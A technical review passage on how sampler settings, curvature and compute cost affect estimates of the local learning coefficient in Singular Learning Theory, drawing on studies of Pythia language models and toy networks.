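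So an estimate of 300 could be nearly right or too low by a factor of 10,000. Real landscapes have a mixture of curvatures. Ji and colleagues measured this mixture for each component of the one-billion-parameter Pythia on a bracket-matching task. They found no gap between constrained and free directions, and therefore no natural point at which to stop counting the constrained ones. Over the upper part of the range they examined, making the count 100 times more sensitive to gentle curvature raised it about 16-fold.

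The estimates also come from a very different part of the loss landscape than the compression test. At nβ = 30, λ̂ = 300 means that the loss rises by 10 on average over the draws. If the loss is an average per token, the perturbed models' total loss exceeds the 10.8 that comes from guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens. If the loss is a sum over the context, the rise is only about 0.005 per token. The compression test allows a rise of 0.5 per token, which is a twentieth of the first figure and 100 times the second. The per-token average fits better with Ji and colleagues' SGLD runs on the one-billion-parameter model, in which chains under standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions.

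Curvature could explain the correlation without any change in λ. In the quadratic formula, λ̂ is approximately 0.05 times the sum of the curvatures when each is far below 10. For a quadratic loss, rounding with spacing h raises the loss by about h²/24 times the same sum. So a checkpoint with greater total curvature would have a higher λ̂ and need a finer grid, even if the number of constrained directions stayed the same. For a fixed range m, the critical n_q would grow roughly as the square root of λ̂, and a straight line can fit such a curve very well.

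Under this explanation, the amount of absolute noise a model tolerates should fall steadily as λ̂ rises, because for a quadratic loss both depend on the same sum of curvatures. But Urdshals and colleagues found no such simple relation. Either the spread of curvatures changes during training or the perturbations are too large for a quadratic approximation, and the published results don't show which.

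## How much do the estimates depend on the sampler's settings?

The settings nβ and γ define the distribution being sampled, so changing them would change a model's estimate even if the sampler were perfect. Step size and chain length affect the estimate by determining how closely the draws follow that distribution.

### What goes wrong

| Setting | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | The chain ends before it has spread out, so λ̂ is too low | Numerical error inflates λ̂, and then the chain diverges |
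| nβ | Gently curved directions hardly count | The chain needs smaller steps, more of them and larger batches |
| γ | The chain escapes to lower loss, and λ̂ can turn negative | The pull fixes the draws, whatever the loss looks like |
| Steps per chain | λ̂ is too low | The chain costs more and has longer to drift away |
| Discarded early steps | The low losses near the start reduce the average | Useful draws go to waste |
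| Batch size | Noise in the gradients inflates λ̂ | Each step costs more |

When γ is very large, the draws are just Gaussian noise around the checkpoint, which one could generate without running a chain. This problem is easy to miss because the results are smooth and repeatable. For a quadratic loss, λ̂ then becomes nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures.

Chain length causes a similar problem. Timaeus, the research group behind much of the work on language models, reports that a few hundred draws from a handful of chains often give consistent measurements even for large models, but chains that all stop too early will also agree with one another. With the settings for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia (a step size of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and γ = 300), and assuming the plain SGLD update, doubling the chain from 100 to 200 steps would nearly double the contribution of every gently curved direction. Averaging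 only the last tenth of the 100 steps instead of all of them would have almost the same effect, so the number of discarded steps matters whenever a chain has not settled.

Batch size seems to matter less, at least when batches are large. Hoogland and colleagues tried batches of 1,024 to 8,192 on their regression transformer and found a negligible effect. The number of examples they drew the batches from also stopped mattering once it was large enough. However, the language-model studies use batches of 32 or 100, which these tests don't cover.

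### Published settings

| Model | Source | Step size | Steps per chain | nβ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer language model | Hoogland and colleagues | 3 × 10⁻³ | 200 | 21.7 | 300 |
| Two-layer language model | Hoogland and colleagues | 10⁻³ | 200 | 21.7 | 100 |
| Same two-layer model | Wang and colleagues | 10⁻³ | 200 | 30 | 200 |
| Regression transformer | Hoogland and colleagues | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,000 | 66.7 | 13.3 |
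| Pythia, 14 million to 6.9 billion | Urdshals and colleagues | 10⁻³ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 200 or 100 | 30 | 300 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | Chen and Murfet | 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 10 | 300 |
| Deep linear networks, 1 to 100 million | Lau and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 72,000 | 1 |

Among the small transformers, only the regression transformer's chains had a fixed burn-in, which discarded the first 1,000 steps. The two studies of the two-layer language model kept every step.

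Settings also vary between experiments within a single paper. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) used step sizes from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³ and chains of 400 to 2,000 steps in five experiments on toy models, with γ = 5 in one and γ = 1 in the rest. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used a step size of 10⁻⁷ on a much larger model, a reward model (which scores answers) built on Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It sampled from the same kind of localized posterior, but to measure susceptibilities, which describe how a model responds to small changes in its data, rather than the LLC.

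### One landscape, many estimates

The quadratic formula shows how much nβ and γ alone can change the estimate. The table gives the estimates a perfect sampler would return on an invented landscape with 27,300 constrained directions and a true λ of 13,650. The curvature is 1,000 in 20 of these directions and 100 in another 80. Each further tenfold drop in curvature quadruples the number of directions, ending with 20,480 directions at curvature 0.01.

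| nβ | γ | Threshold γ/(nβ) | λ̂ | Settings from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,000 | 100 | 54 | None of the studies above |
| 10 | 300 | 30 | 113 | Chen and Murfet, Pythia |
| 30 | 300 | 10 | 220 | Urdshals and colleagues, Pythia |
| 30 | 200 | 6.7 | 280 | Wang and colleagues, two-layer model |
| 21.7 | 100 | 4.6 | 348 | Hoogland and colleagues, two-layer model |
| 300 | 300 | 1 | 849 | None of the studies above |
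| 66.7 | 13.3 | 0.2 | 2,084 | Hoogland and colleagues, regression |
| 72,000 | 1 | 0.00001 | 13,635 | Lau and colleagues, deep linear networks |

The two published settings for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia give estimates that differ by almost a factor of two on this landscape. Across the transformer settings, the estimate varies 18-fold. Only the setting in the last row gives an estimate close to the true value.

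Urdshals and colleagues note that in principle any inverse temperature is valid, because the factor nβ in front of the estimator should cancel the effect of tempering. In the quadratic formula, it does so only for directions with curvature far above the threshold. For directions with curvature far below it, λ̂ grows in proportion to nβ.

A real model need not have this mixture of curvatures, but in the available measurements the estimate also rises with nβ/γ. Ji and colleagues calculated the quadratic part of the estimate for each component of the one-billion-parameter Pythia over a wide range of nβ/γ, with each weight measured relative to its typical size. Raising the ratio from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the typical estimate about fivefold.

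### How far is practice from the theoretical temperature?

Watanabe's choice, β = 1/log n, gives nβ = n/log n, which for Pythia depends on what counts as the dataset. The full training run used about 146 million contexts, for which n/log n is 7.8 million, or 260,000 times the value of 30 that Urdshals and colleagues used. The chains for one estimate of the largest model used only 12,800 contexts, but even with that as n, n/log n is about 1,350, or 45 times their value. If the 30 multiplies an average loss per token rather than a sum over the context, both ratios are about 2,000 times larger.

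Urdshals and colleagues call 1/log n "too small for stable estimation in our settings", but their own β, 30/n, is even smaller whenever n exceeds about 150. Their sentence is correct if "too small" refers to the temperature, 1/β, because their chains run at a much higher temperature than the theory recommends. It would also be correct if n were the batch size of 32, since n/log n would then be 9.2, below their nβ of 30. But the n in the theorem is the size of the dataset.

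The theoretical temperature is hard to use on large models. Raising nβ from 30 to 72,000 makes the steepest directions about 2,400 times stiffer, so the step size must shrink by the same factor. The random noise the sampler adds at each step then shrinks by a factor of about 49, while the noise from small batches stays the same size. Restoring the original ratio between the two would require batches 2,400 times larger, or about 77,000 contexts instead of 32. Hoogland and colleagues also report that the gradient term overwhelms the added noise, so the sampler needs larger batches and longer chains. The theoretical temperature is practical for small networks. Furman and Lau used it to compare samplers on one such network, with nβ rising from 22 to about 8,700 as the dataset grew.

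Hoogland and colleagues set nβ = m/log m, where m is the batch size. The theorem doesn't justify this rule, which makes the estimate depend on batch size when batch size should affect only noise and compute. They also didn't follow the rule everywhere. It would give 148 for the regression transformer, but their table lists 66.7, a value that matches their search grid.

### How researchers choose the settings

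Researchers usually choose the settings by trying many combinations and looking at the results. Hoogland and colleagues, who give the most detailed guide, recommend a step size large enough for λ̂ to settle within the chain but small enough to avoid numerical problems. Within that limit, they recommend making γ as small as possible without letting the chain escape to a better solution, and β as large as possible without exceeding 1/log n.

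They search over a grid of step sizes, gradient strengths and pull strengths, and plot the loss and the running estimate along each chain to spot the failures listed above. They then test the chosen settings on earlier checkpoints, because settings that work at the end of training can make chains diverge on checkpoints from near the start.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes nearly the same procedure. Its authors sampled networks trained on data from physical systems, such as granular materials, and judged the chains mainly by eye. In a good chain, the loss rises above its starting value and then fluctuates around a steady average. They widened the search until one combination of settings worked at every checkpoint they had selected.

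These checks can show that a chain has settled, but not that the estimate is close to λ. A strong pull makes a chain settle quickly, so choosing settings by these checks tends to favor a large γ. This is presumably why the guide says to keep γ small. A better test of accuracy is whether λ̂ stays level over a range of nβ and γ. On the invented landscape, it does not stay level anywhere near the published transformer settings. With γ = 300, raising nβ from 30 to 300 to 3,000 raises λ̂ from 220 to 849 to 3,001.

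Lakkapragada's experiments show the difference between a stable estimate and a correct one. He tuned the settings for stability, and then estimated λ for polynomials fitted to 500 data points. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients and is a regular model, so its λ is (d + 1)/2. The estimates were lower, especially when the inputs covered a narrower interval. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs lets different coefficients give the same function. But two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. (With more than 500 coefficients, the data do leave some directions free, but this can't explain a shortfall at lower degrees.)

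Curvature is a better explanation. Halving the width of the interval around zero divides the curvature for the coefficient of x¹⁰ by 2²⁰, or about a million. The coefficient still counts fully toward λ, but its curvature can fall far below the sampler's threshold. In a separate test on low-rank linear networks, whose λ is also known, a curve fitted to the estimates had coefficients 13% to 14% smaller than those in the exact formula.

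Researchers who choose settings by eye can also influence the result. If they look at the whole λ̂ curve before choosing, they may prefer settings that produce clear stages. They would reduce this risk by first fixing the settings on a few checkpoints, and by also reporting curves for other reasonable settings. Urdshals and colleagues ran sweeps before their main measurements, but report estimates at only one combination of nβ and γ.

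### Does preconditioning reduce the sensitivity?

In a review of its work in 2024, Timaeus says that techniques from adaptive optimizers such as RMSProp significantly improved the quality of its results and made them much less sensitive to settings. The review gives no data. The best published evidence is Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests on deep linear networks and attention heads, which support the claim that these techniques reduce sensitivity to step size.

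That evidence doesn't cover nβ and γ. Preconditioning isn't supposed to change the target distribution, so the estimates for the invented landscape would be the same with or without it. It also hasn't removed the need for tuning in large models. Urdshals and colleagues used a preconditioned sampler and still needed six different step sizes for nine Pythia models.

Preconditioning also makes published step sizes harder to compare. For a parameter whose gradient is typically 0.01, RMSProp turns a nominal step of 3 × 10⁻⁶ into 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the same reported step size can produce very different steps in two papers.

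### Which comparisons are valid?

Researchers usually defend comparing checkpoints of one model at fixed settings by arguing that a constant bias does not affect the comparison. If every estimate in a run is too low by the same amount or proportion, the curve still rises and falls at the right times. Urdshals and colleagues rely on this argument when they compare checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues provide some evidence that the order of checkpoints is robust to the choice of loss. They recalculated λ̂ for eight checkpoints of the regression transformer using a loss that fits the theory better. The order stayed the same, and the values barely changed except at the last checkpoint. This test did not vary nβ or γ.

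The objection is that the bias depends on curvature, which changes during training. Suppose the weights in a layer double and a normalization step cancels the change. The model's predictions and λ stay the same, but each weight must now move twice as far to have the same effect, so the curvature falls by a factor of four. If this happened throughout the invented landscape, λ̂ would drop from 220 to 95 at the Pythia settings.

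Ji and colleagues found changes this large in the one-billion-parameter Pythia, where the total curvature of each component fell during training by a median factor of 9.4 before rising again late in the run. A uniform fall of that size would take the invented landscape from 220 to 56. However, Ji and colleagues measured curvature on a bracket-matching task, and Urdshals and colleagues' estimates for the same model on ordinary text rise smoothly, so we can't use the bracket results to work out how large the bias is in those estimates.

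The settings can even change which of two checkpoints has the higher estimate. Suppose one checkpoint has 400 constrained directions with curvature 100, and another has 2,000 with curvature 1. The true values of λ are 200 and 1,000. At a threshold of 10, the estimates are 182 and 91, which is the wrong order. At a threshold of 1, they are 198 and 500, which is the right order. Wang and colleagues' ordering of their attention heads may well be correct if the heads have similar curvatures, but keeping the settings fixed doesn't guarantee it.

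Comparisons within a run are still the most useful. A change in λ̂ is credible if it also appears at other values of nβ and γ and is large compared with the sampling noise. For the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues report an average standard deviation of 4.2 across estimates repeated with different random seeds. The falls of 12 and 44 during training are clearly larger than this, but the final rise of 3.6 is not. A curve that uses the same seed throughout can't show how much of a small change would remain with a different seed.

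Comparisons between models sampled with different step sizes are not reliable. With Urdshals and colleagues' step sizes and chain lengths, a direction with the same slight curvature would contribute about 24 times as much to the estimate for the smallest Pythia as for the largest, before any effect of preconditioning. A plot of λ̂ against model size would therefore reflect differences in sampler settings as well as differences between the models. Using one step size for all the models wouldn't fully solve the problem, because their curvatures would still differ. A fair comparison would need chains that have settled in every model and a check that the ranking holds across a range of thresholds.

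Estimates from different papers can differ even in how their settings are defined. For the two-layer language model, nβ = 21.7 multiplies the loss averaged over 1,023 predicted tokens. The equivalent value for the summed loss would be 0.021. The pull in Hoogland and colleagues' written formula for the sampler is also half as strong as their formula for the posterior implies. If their code follows the sampler formula, γ = 100 is equivalent to γ = 50 in the posterior formula, and the estimate of 348 in the table becomes 524. To compare absolute values from two papers, researchers would first have to re-estimate both models with the same code and settings.

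## Do the estimates add anything to loss and curvature?

Training records the loss of every checkpoint, and researchers can calculate total curvature without running a chain. An LLC estimate for the largest Pythia takes hours, so it is worth computing only if it provides information that loss and curvature don't.

### The loss

Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on all the parameters of the one-billion-parameter Pythia at each of its 154 checkpoints. The data were strings of nested brackets, with either two or four bracket types, and the loss counted only the predictions of closing brackets. Across the checkpoints, the correlation between λ̂ and this loss was −0.989 with two bracket types and −0.991 with four.

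The estimator itself produces this result if the perturbed models are all about equally bad. With L̄ as the average loss along the chain,

λ̂ = nβ·L̄ − nβ·L(w*)

If L̄ is the same at every checkpoint, the first term is constant, so λ̂ is just the loss curve turned upside down. Ji and colleagues' chains moved the weights so far that the models lost most of what they had learned. At the final checkpoint, the average loss on closing brackets was 1.4 without perturbation and 10.6 along the chain, nearly as bad as guessing uniformly.

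A single L̄ fitted to all the checkpoints explains 86% of the variance in λ̂ with two bracket types and 92% with four. The correlations are higher than these figures suggest because a correlation allows any slope, while a constant L̄ fixes the slope at −nβ. So L̄ changes somewhat during training.

From step 2,000 onwards, a constant L̄ explains only 18% and 49% of the variance. Only 12 checkpoints come before that step, but the loss falls so steeply across them that they probably account for much of the 0.99. Later the loss changes slowly, and differences in L̄ matter more. Those differences may reflect something about the landscape, or they may be noise from two chains of 210 steps.

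The 0.99 also comes from unusual settings (nβ = 1.77 and γ = 0.1), so it may not apply to Urdshals and colleagues' estimates, which use a much stronger pull and start at step 2,000. With their nβ of 30 and a constant L̄, the loss would have to fall by 3.3 nats for λ̂ to rise by 100. Plotting their estimates against the loss would show how much of the rise in λ̂ the fall in loss explains.

For single components, the sampled estimate seems to add information to loss and curvature. Ji and colleagues tested how well a linear readout from an early layer could recover the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket, which the model needs for the task. With four bracket types, the median rank correlation between a component's λ̂ and this readout over training was 0.75. It was still 0.46 after controlling for training progress, loss and weight size, but the corresponding figure with two bracket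 types was only 0.24. The correlations for curvature and for the effect of removing a component fell to about zero after controlling for training progress. However, changes in λ̂ between checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.05 with changes in the readout, so although both rise over the same long stretch of training, λ̂ doesn't show when the readout improves.

### Separating curvature from the rest

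The quadratic formula predicts λ̂ from curvature alone. To measure what it misses, Ji and colleagues compared K, the true rise in loss, with its quadratic approximation Q on the same perturbed models. They defined K as the divergence of the perturbed model's predictions from the checkpoint's. The curvatures of this loss form the Fisher information matrix, which describes how steeply the model's predictions change in each parameter direction.

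The procedure works on one component at a time, and the model has 144: 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward layers.

1. Measure displacements relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix.
2. Draw 128 random displacements from a Gaussian with standard deviation r, and test each one together with its opposite.
3. Discard any draw that changes the predictions by more than 0.02 nats, the loss by more than 0.1 or the accuracy by more than two percentage points, or that moves any matrix by more than half its typical weight.
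4. Give each remaining draw the weight e^(−τK), where τ plays the role of nβ, and multiply the weighted average of K by τ.
5. Repeat step 4 with Q in place of K, and subtract.

The reweighting serves the same purpose as the sampler but doesn't use a chain, which could drift away. At r = 0.025, almost every draw stayed within the limits, but at r = 0.2, all 256 draws stayed within them in only 52% of cases.

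Testing each displacement with its opposite cancels the odd powers of r, so the average rise in loss is approximately

r²·A + r⁴·B

where A is half the sum of the curvatures and B is the quartic coefficient. For example, the loss u²/2 + u⁴/10 rises on average by r²/2 + 0.3·r⁴. The second term is 0.6% of the first at r = 0.1 and 60% at r = 1, so the split depends on how far the draws go.

Reweighting breaks down at large τ, when a few draws carry most of the weight. In that range, Ji and colleagues sampled directly from the Gaussian posterior of the quadratic approximation and calculated the correction for 33 components at 28 checkpoints. At τr² = 10,000, with r = 0.0125, the median quartic remainder was 0.032% of the estimate, and 90% of the remainders were below 0.33%. This close to the checkpoint, λ̂ is for practical purposes a function of curvature.

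The remainder grows with distance. In separate runs at r = 0.4, λ̂ for one feed-forward layer at step 2,000 was 44% above its quadratic value, although the draws had already left the region where predictions are preserved. B also tracks a component's ordinary SGLD estimate over training (partial rank correlation 0.50), while A does not (−0.07). So the SGLD estimates do reflect something beyond curvature in this model. But B changes in nearly the same way in every component and has a slightly negative correlation with the effect of removing one, so it provides little information about a component's role.

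A tiny remainder doesn't rule out higher-order degeneracy. Suppose a million directions have no curvature, and the loss rises as 10⁻⁷·u⁴ along each. Together they would add 250,000 to the true λ, but only about 0.5 to the estimate at r = 0.0125 and τr² = 10,000. Their combined B would be 0.3, within the range Ji and colleagues found for feed-forward layers late in training.

λ also adds nothing to a count of curved directions, even in theory, if the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes affect the predictions is the same everywhere near the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues prove that λ is then exactly half the rank of the Fisher matrix. If that number varies, λ can differ from half the rank. For example, the loss (y + x²)² has λ = 1/2, but freezing y at zero leaves x⁴, which has λ = 1/4 and no curvature at the minimum. Estimating λ for one component while freezing the others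 can therefore create a degeneracy that the full model doesn't have.

The simplest summary of curvature is the trace, the sum of the curvatures, which researchers can estimate by multiplying the curvature matrix by random vectors. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) tracks the trace alongside the LLC but notes that positive and negative curvatures can cancel away from a minimum. The Fisher matrix avoids this problem because it has no negative curvatures.

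### A count that keeps growing

Raising τ lowers the soft threshold on curvature, here 1/(τr²), and changes the quadratic estimate from a sum of curvatures into a count of constrained directions. If these directions were clearly separated from the free ones, the estimate would level off once it included them all, and that level would be a natural value for λ.

Ji and colleagues looked for such a level by estimating the distribution of curvatures in all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. The table applies their median results for the final checkpoint to a component with A = 0.05, a typical value for an attention head. The last column shows an invented component with the same A that is curved equally in 1,000 directions and flat in all others.

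| τr² | Estimate from Pythia's curvatures | Estimate with a clear gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10² | 4 | 5 |
| 10³ | 29 | 45 |
| 10⁴ | 140 | 250 |
| 10⁵ | 540 | 455 |
| 10⁶ | 2,150 | 495 |
| 10⁷ | about 14,000 | 500 |
| 10⁸ | about 120,000 | 500 |

With a gap, the estimate settles at 500. Pythia's estimate roughly quadruples with each of the two tenfold increases in τr² up to 10⁶, then grows faster as the many directions with very small curvature begin to contribute. A power law describes the middle of the table. If the number of directions with curvature above t is proportional to t^(−0.6), the estimate grows as (τr²)^0.6, or about fourfold for each tenfold increase in τr².

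The true λ still exists, and it can't exceed 1.05 million for an attention head in this model, which has 2.1 million parameters. The estimate must therefore stop growing at some point, but it is still growing at the theoretically recommended temperature. If each of the 300 billion training tokens counts as a data point, n/log n is about 11 billion. With r = 0.1, this gives τr² of about 10⁸, the last row of the table, where the estimate grows more than eightfold for each tenfold increase in τr².

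Referring to "the" LLC of such a model is therefore misleading, because an estimate does not approximate one fixed number. A curve of λ̂ against nβ would be more informative than any single value. These measurements cover individual components on one synthetic task. A whole model on ordinary text could behave differently, but only if it had a gap that none of its components showed here.

A count that depends on resolution can still be useful. *Flatness After All?* (2025) argues that researchers should use a "soft rank" of the curvature matrix, which is a count of this kind, to judge how well a network will generalize, instead of the trace, which measures total curvature. It points out that networks can generalize well at minima that look arbitrarily sharp when measured by the trace. If this is right, the count gives information that the trace doesn't, but researchers could calculate it without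 SGLD.

### Does λ̂ show which components matter?

Ji and colleagues also compared the geometry with a causal test. They removed each component by setting its output weights to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They had already identified 26 components that carry out the bracket matching, using only interventions and not the geometry.

The λ̂ estimates for the final checkpoint come from a sampler that accepts or rejects each step, with r = 0.1 and τ = 1,000. The table gives the rank correlation between λ̂ and the effect of removal.

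| Comparison | Bracket strings | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| All 144 components | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| The 128 attention heads | 0.51 | −0.18 |
| All components, with the same noise for every weight | 0.86 | 0.56 |

The natural text contained only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings. When Ji and colleagues reduced each component's output by just 1% instead of removing it, the correlation on natural text was still only 0.19, so the gap can't be explained by removal being too drastic to compare with small perturbations. They attribute the mismatch to the fact that removal changes the network in one direction, while λ̂ averages over all directions.

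In the last row, the result on natural text changes from 0.16 to 0.56 depending on whether the noise is scaled to the size of the weights or equal for every weight. Ranking the components also doesn't require an LLC estimate, because at these settings the Fisher trace gives almost the same ranking as λ̂ (0.997 on bracket strings).

SLT doesn't predict that λ matches the effect of removal. Suppose a model's output is s·θ plus Gaussian noise, with the trained θ equal to 1. Then λ is 1/2 for any nonzero s, while the effect of setting θ to zero grows as s². The correlation of 0.64 arises because at low τ the estimate measures the strength of the constraints, which doesn't affect the true λ.

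Over training, changes in a component's Fisher trace had a correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing it, as reported earlier, but this mostly reflects a trend shared by the whole model. The correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own removal effect with the median over all components, and 0.26 when they used the removal effect of a randomly chosen other component.

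The count at τr² = 10⁶ is more specific. Its changes correlate at 0.40 with the component's own removal effect and at 0.13 with the median. But for the 26 components that perform the task, the correlation with their own removal effect is only 0.09. Ji and colleagues attribute this to these components growing stronger along directions that the data already constrain, which raises the sum of the curvatures but not the count. This is a problem for using λ to monitor how mechanisms develop, because a better approximation to λ could be worse at tracking a known mechanism as it grows.

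A much simpler measurement does better than either. Ji and colleagues scaled a component's output slightly up and down and measured the curvature in that one direction. Changes in this curvature had a 0.97 correlation with changes in the removal effect, and adding it to the controls reduced the Fisher trace's correlation from 0.51 to 0.07. Some correlation with the removal effect is expected, because removing a component means scaling its output to zero.

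A component's curvature also depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues swapped groups of weights between checkpoints to find out where changes in the trace came from. They attributed 44% of the change to later parts of the network, 35% to earlier parts and only 21% to the component's own weights. The λ̂ of an attention head can therefore change a good deal even if the head's weights hardly change.

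Curvature does miss some of the interaction between components. For pairs of components in the bracket circuit, Ji and colleagues measured how changing one alters the network's response to the other, which the Fisher matrix doesn't capture. On three fresh sets of strings, this measurement had a partial rank correlation of 0.14 to 0.16 with the extra effect of removing both components, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. The correlation is small but repeatable. However, it comes from a separate measurement of pairs, not from the LLC estimates that researchers usually report.

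### Degeneracy at finite data

Supporters of the LLC argue that degeneracy matters more than curvature as the amount of data grows. In Urdshals and colleagues' theorem on description length, curvature affects only a bounded remainder, so with enough data any difference in λ has a larger effect than curvature.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues for measuring an exponent instead of a curvature, because a curvature trace misses higher-order directions and changes when the weights are rescaled. At finite nβ and γ, however, rescaling the weights also changes λ̂.

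In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the theorem but doubts that it describes real networks. His first objection is that exact degeneracy is fragile. Networks usually only approximate a simple solution, for instance by building a polynomial out of sigmoid functions. Almost any approximation error slightly curves the flat directions, so with infinite data the model is regular, apart from exact symmetries of the architecture.

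Vaintrob considers the effect of those symmetries small. For example, in an attention head of the one-billion-parameter Pythia, one can insert any invertible 256 × 256 matrix and its inverse between the value and output matrices without changing the head's output. This symmetry accounts for 65,536 free directions, or about 3% of the head's parameters.

His second objection is that, in the worst case, guaranteeing that the asymptotic formula holds takes a number of data points exponential in some power of the number of parameters. He concedes that this objection is weak on its own, because worst cases often don't occur in practice.

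A quadratic example shows when an approximately singular model is good enough. The example has 1,000 directions with curvature 1 and another 1,000 with curvature 10⁻⁶. With a standard Gaussian prior, the complexity penalty is ½·Σ log(1 + nμ), where μ is each direction's curvature.

| Data points | Cost of the steep directions | Cost of the gentle directions | Slope against log n |
|---|---|---|---|
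| 10⁴ | 4,605 | 5 | 505 |
| 10⁶ | 6,908 | 347 | 750 |
| 10⁹ | 10,362 | 3,454 | 999 |

The true λ is 1,000, but with 10,000 data points the model behaves as if λ were about 500. Treating the gentle directions as exactly flat is therefore a good approximation for a wide range of n, even though it is wrong as n goes to infinity. This works only because the two groups of curvatures differ by a factor of a million. If the curvatures were spread across that range, the slope would keep rising and no single λ would describe a wide range of n.

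Vaintrob argues that real networks are of this second kind. His main example is learning to factor a weight matrix into two smaller ones. SLT makes a special prediction if some of the target's singular values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, he says, most singular values roughly follow a power law, i^(−α) with α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the 2,000th and 2,001st values differ by about 0.02%, so no obvious point separates large values from negligible ones. He reports that for such values the singular approximation gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong, though he leaves out most of the mathematics.

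He also cites work on networks that learn modular addition. Each neuron's weights in these networks seem to be drawn independently from the same distribution, and the free energy depends mainly on that distribution. The leading coefficient is then an integral over the distribution, whereas in SLT it is always a rational number.

The best reply to Vaintrob's objection is that asymptotic formulas often work long before the limit. The free-energy formula worked this way for the toy model of superposition, but that network has fewer than 20 parameters, and the objection is about high-dimensional networks.

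λ̂ measures the slope in the last column of the table, whether or not singularities explain it, and Vaintrob compares λ̂ to a heat capacity in physics. He and Nina Panickssery found that λ̂ tracks the description length of the algorithm a network learns for modular addition, both when the network generalizes and when it memorizes. He considers results like this valuable but does not see them as evidence for the theory of singularities.

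The disagreement can be tested, because λ̂ should stay nearly constant over a wide range of nβ if a singular model describes the network well at some scale. Vaintrob expected that it wouldn't, and Ji and colleagues' curvature measurements support him for the components of one Pythia model. The compression results don't settle the question, because curvature alone could explain them.

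## What does an estimate cost, and how large a model has been sampled?

One estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia took Urdshals and colleagues about 3.5 hours on an H200, an Nvidia GPU with 141 GB of memory. The four chains processed 26 million tokens in total, the same amount as 12.5 steps of the original training run.

Estimates at all 154 checkpoints would take about 540 GPU-hours and process 4 billion tokens, or 1.3% of the training text. At the same speed, the whole training run would take about 40,000 GPU-hours, but the real run used older hardware and different software, so this is only a rough comparison. If time grows in proportion to parameters and tokens, estimates for all nine Pythia models at all 154 checkpoints would take about 1,050 GPU-hours, half of them for the largest model.

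### What multiplies the bill

A single pass over the checkpoints takes little compute compared with training, but a careful study needs more than one pass. The table applies the 3.5-hour figure to several plans for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

| Plan | GPU-hours | Share of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 3.5 | 0.009% |
| Search over 36 settings on three checkpoints | 380 | 0.9% |
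| All 154 checkpoints, one setting, one seed | 540 | 1.3% |
| All 154 checkpoints, five values of nβ, three seeds | 8,100 | 20% |
| One estimate with chains of 50,000 steps | 1,750 | 4.4% |
| All 154 checkpoints with chains of 50,000 steps | 270,000 | 670% |

The search over 36 settings covers four step sizes, three values of nβ and three of γ. The tests on deep linear networks used chains of 50,000 steps, so repeating those conditions at every checkpoint would take almost seven times as much compute as training the model. Matching the temperature used in those tests as well would be infeasible. It would require batches 2,400 times larger, and chains 2,400 times longer to make up for the smaller steps, so one estimate would take about 20 million GPU-hours.

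Estimating each component separately multiplies the computation again. For each of two bracket tasks and 154 checkpoints, Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on 144 components, 16 layers and the full model of the one-billion-parameter Pythia, a total of 49,588 runs. This was feasible because each run was small, with two chains and batches of eight strings of 128 tokens. A run on one component processed about 330,000 tokens, an eightieth of the 26 million that Urdshals and colleagues used per run. All the runs together processed about 16 billion tokens. At 26 million tokens per run, the total would have been 1.3 trillion, more than four times the text the model was trained on.

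Some of this computation is avoidable. Changing a component in a late layer doesn't change the earlier layers' outputs, so a program can store and reuse them. Ji and colleagues did this when they measured the loss along random displacements. A component in the last layer then took about an eleventh as much computation as one in the first, and the average computation fell by almost half.

### Memory

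A preconditioned sampler keeps at least four numbers for every parameter: its current value, its value at the checkpoint, its gradient and the running average of its squared gradient. At 32-bit precision, these four take 16 bytes per parameter, or 110 GB for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. That leaves about 30 GB of an H200's memory for the intermediate results of each step, so a model of this size only just fits on one H200.

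Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, also stores four numbers per parameter, but it keeps a second running average where the sampler keeps the checkpoint's value. Timaeus nevertheless reports that sampling needs more memory than training. The noise may be one reason, since a program that generates it for the whole model at once has to store a fifth number per parameter, which brings the total to 138 GB.

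Larger models have to be split across devices, and Timaeus uses the two standard methods. In data parallelism, every GPU holds the whole model and processes part of the batch, and the GPUs then average their gradients. This saves time but not parameter memory, and every GPU must add the same noise or the copies of the model will diverge. In model parallelism, each GPU holds only some of the parameters. This suits Langevin sampling because the noise and the pull toward the checkpoint act on each parameter separately, so each GPU can compute them for its own parameters without communicating. Chains are independent, so four GPUs could run the four chains at once and finish in under an hour, using the same number of GPU-hours.

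The next table extends these figures to larger models, assuming the same 26 million tokens per estimate and the same efficiency.

| Parameters | Four 32-bit copies | GPU-hours per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion | 110 GB | 3.5 |
| 70 billion | 1,120 GB | 36 |
| 400 billion | 6,400 GB | 200 |

Timaeus's rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample from its local posterior. This is convincing as a claim about hardware, because a sampling step is a training step with added noise and a pull toward the trained weights. But a sampler can run without producing draws from the intended distribution.

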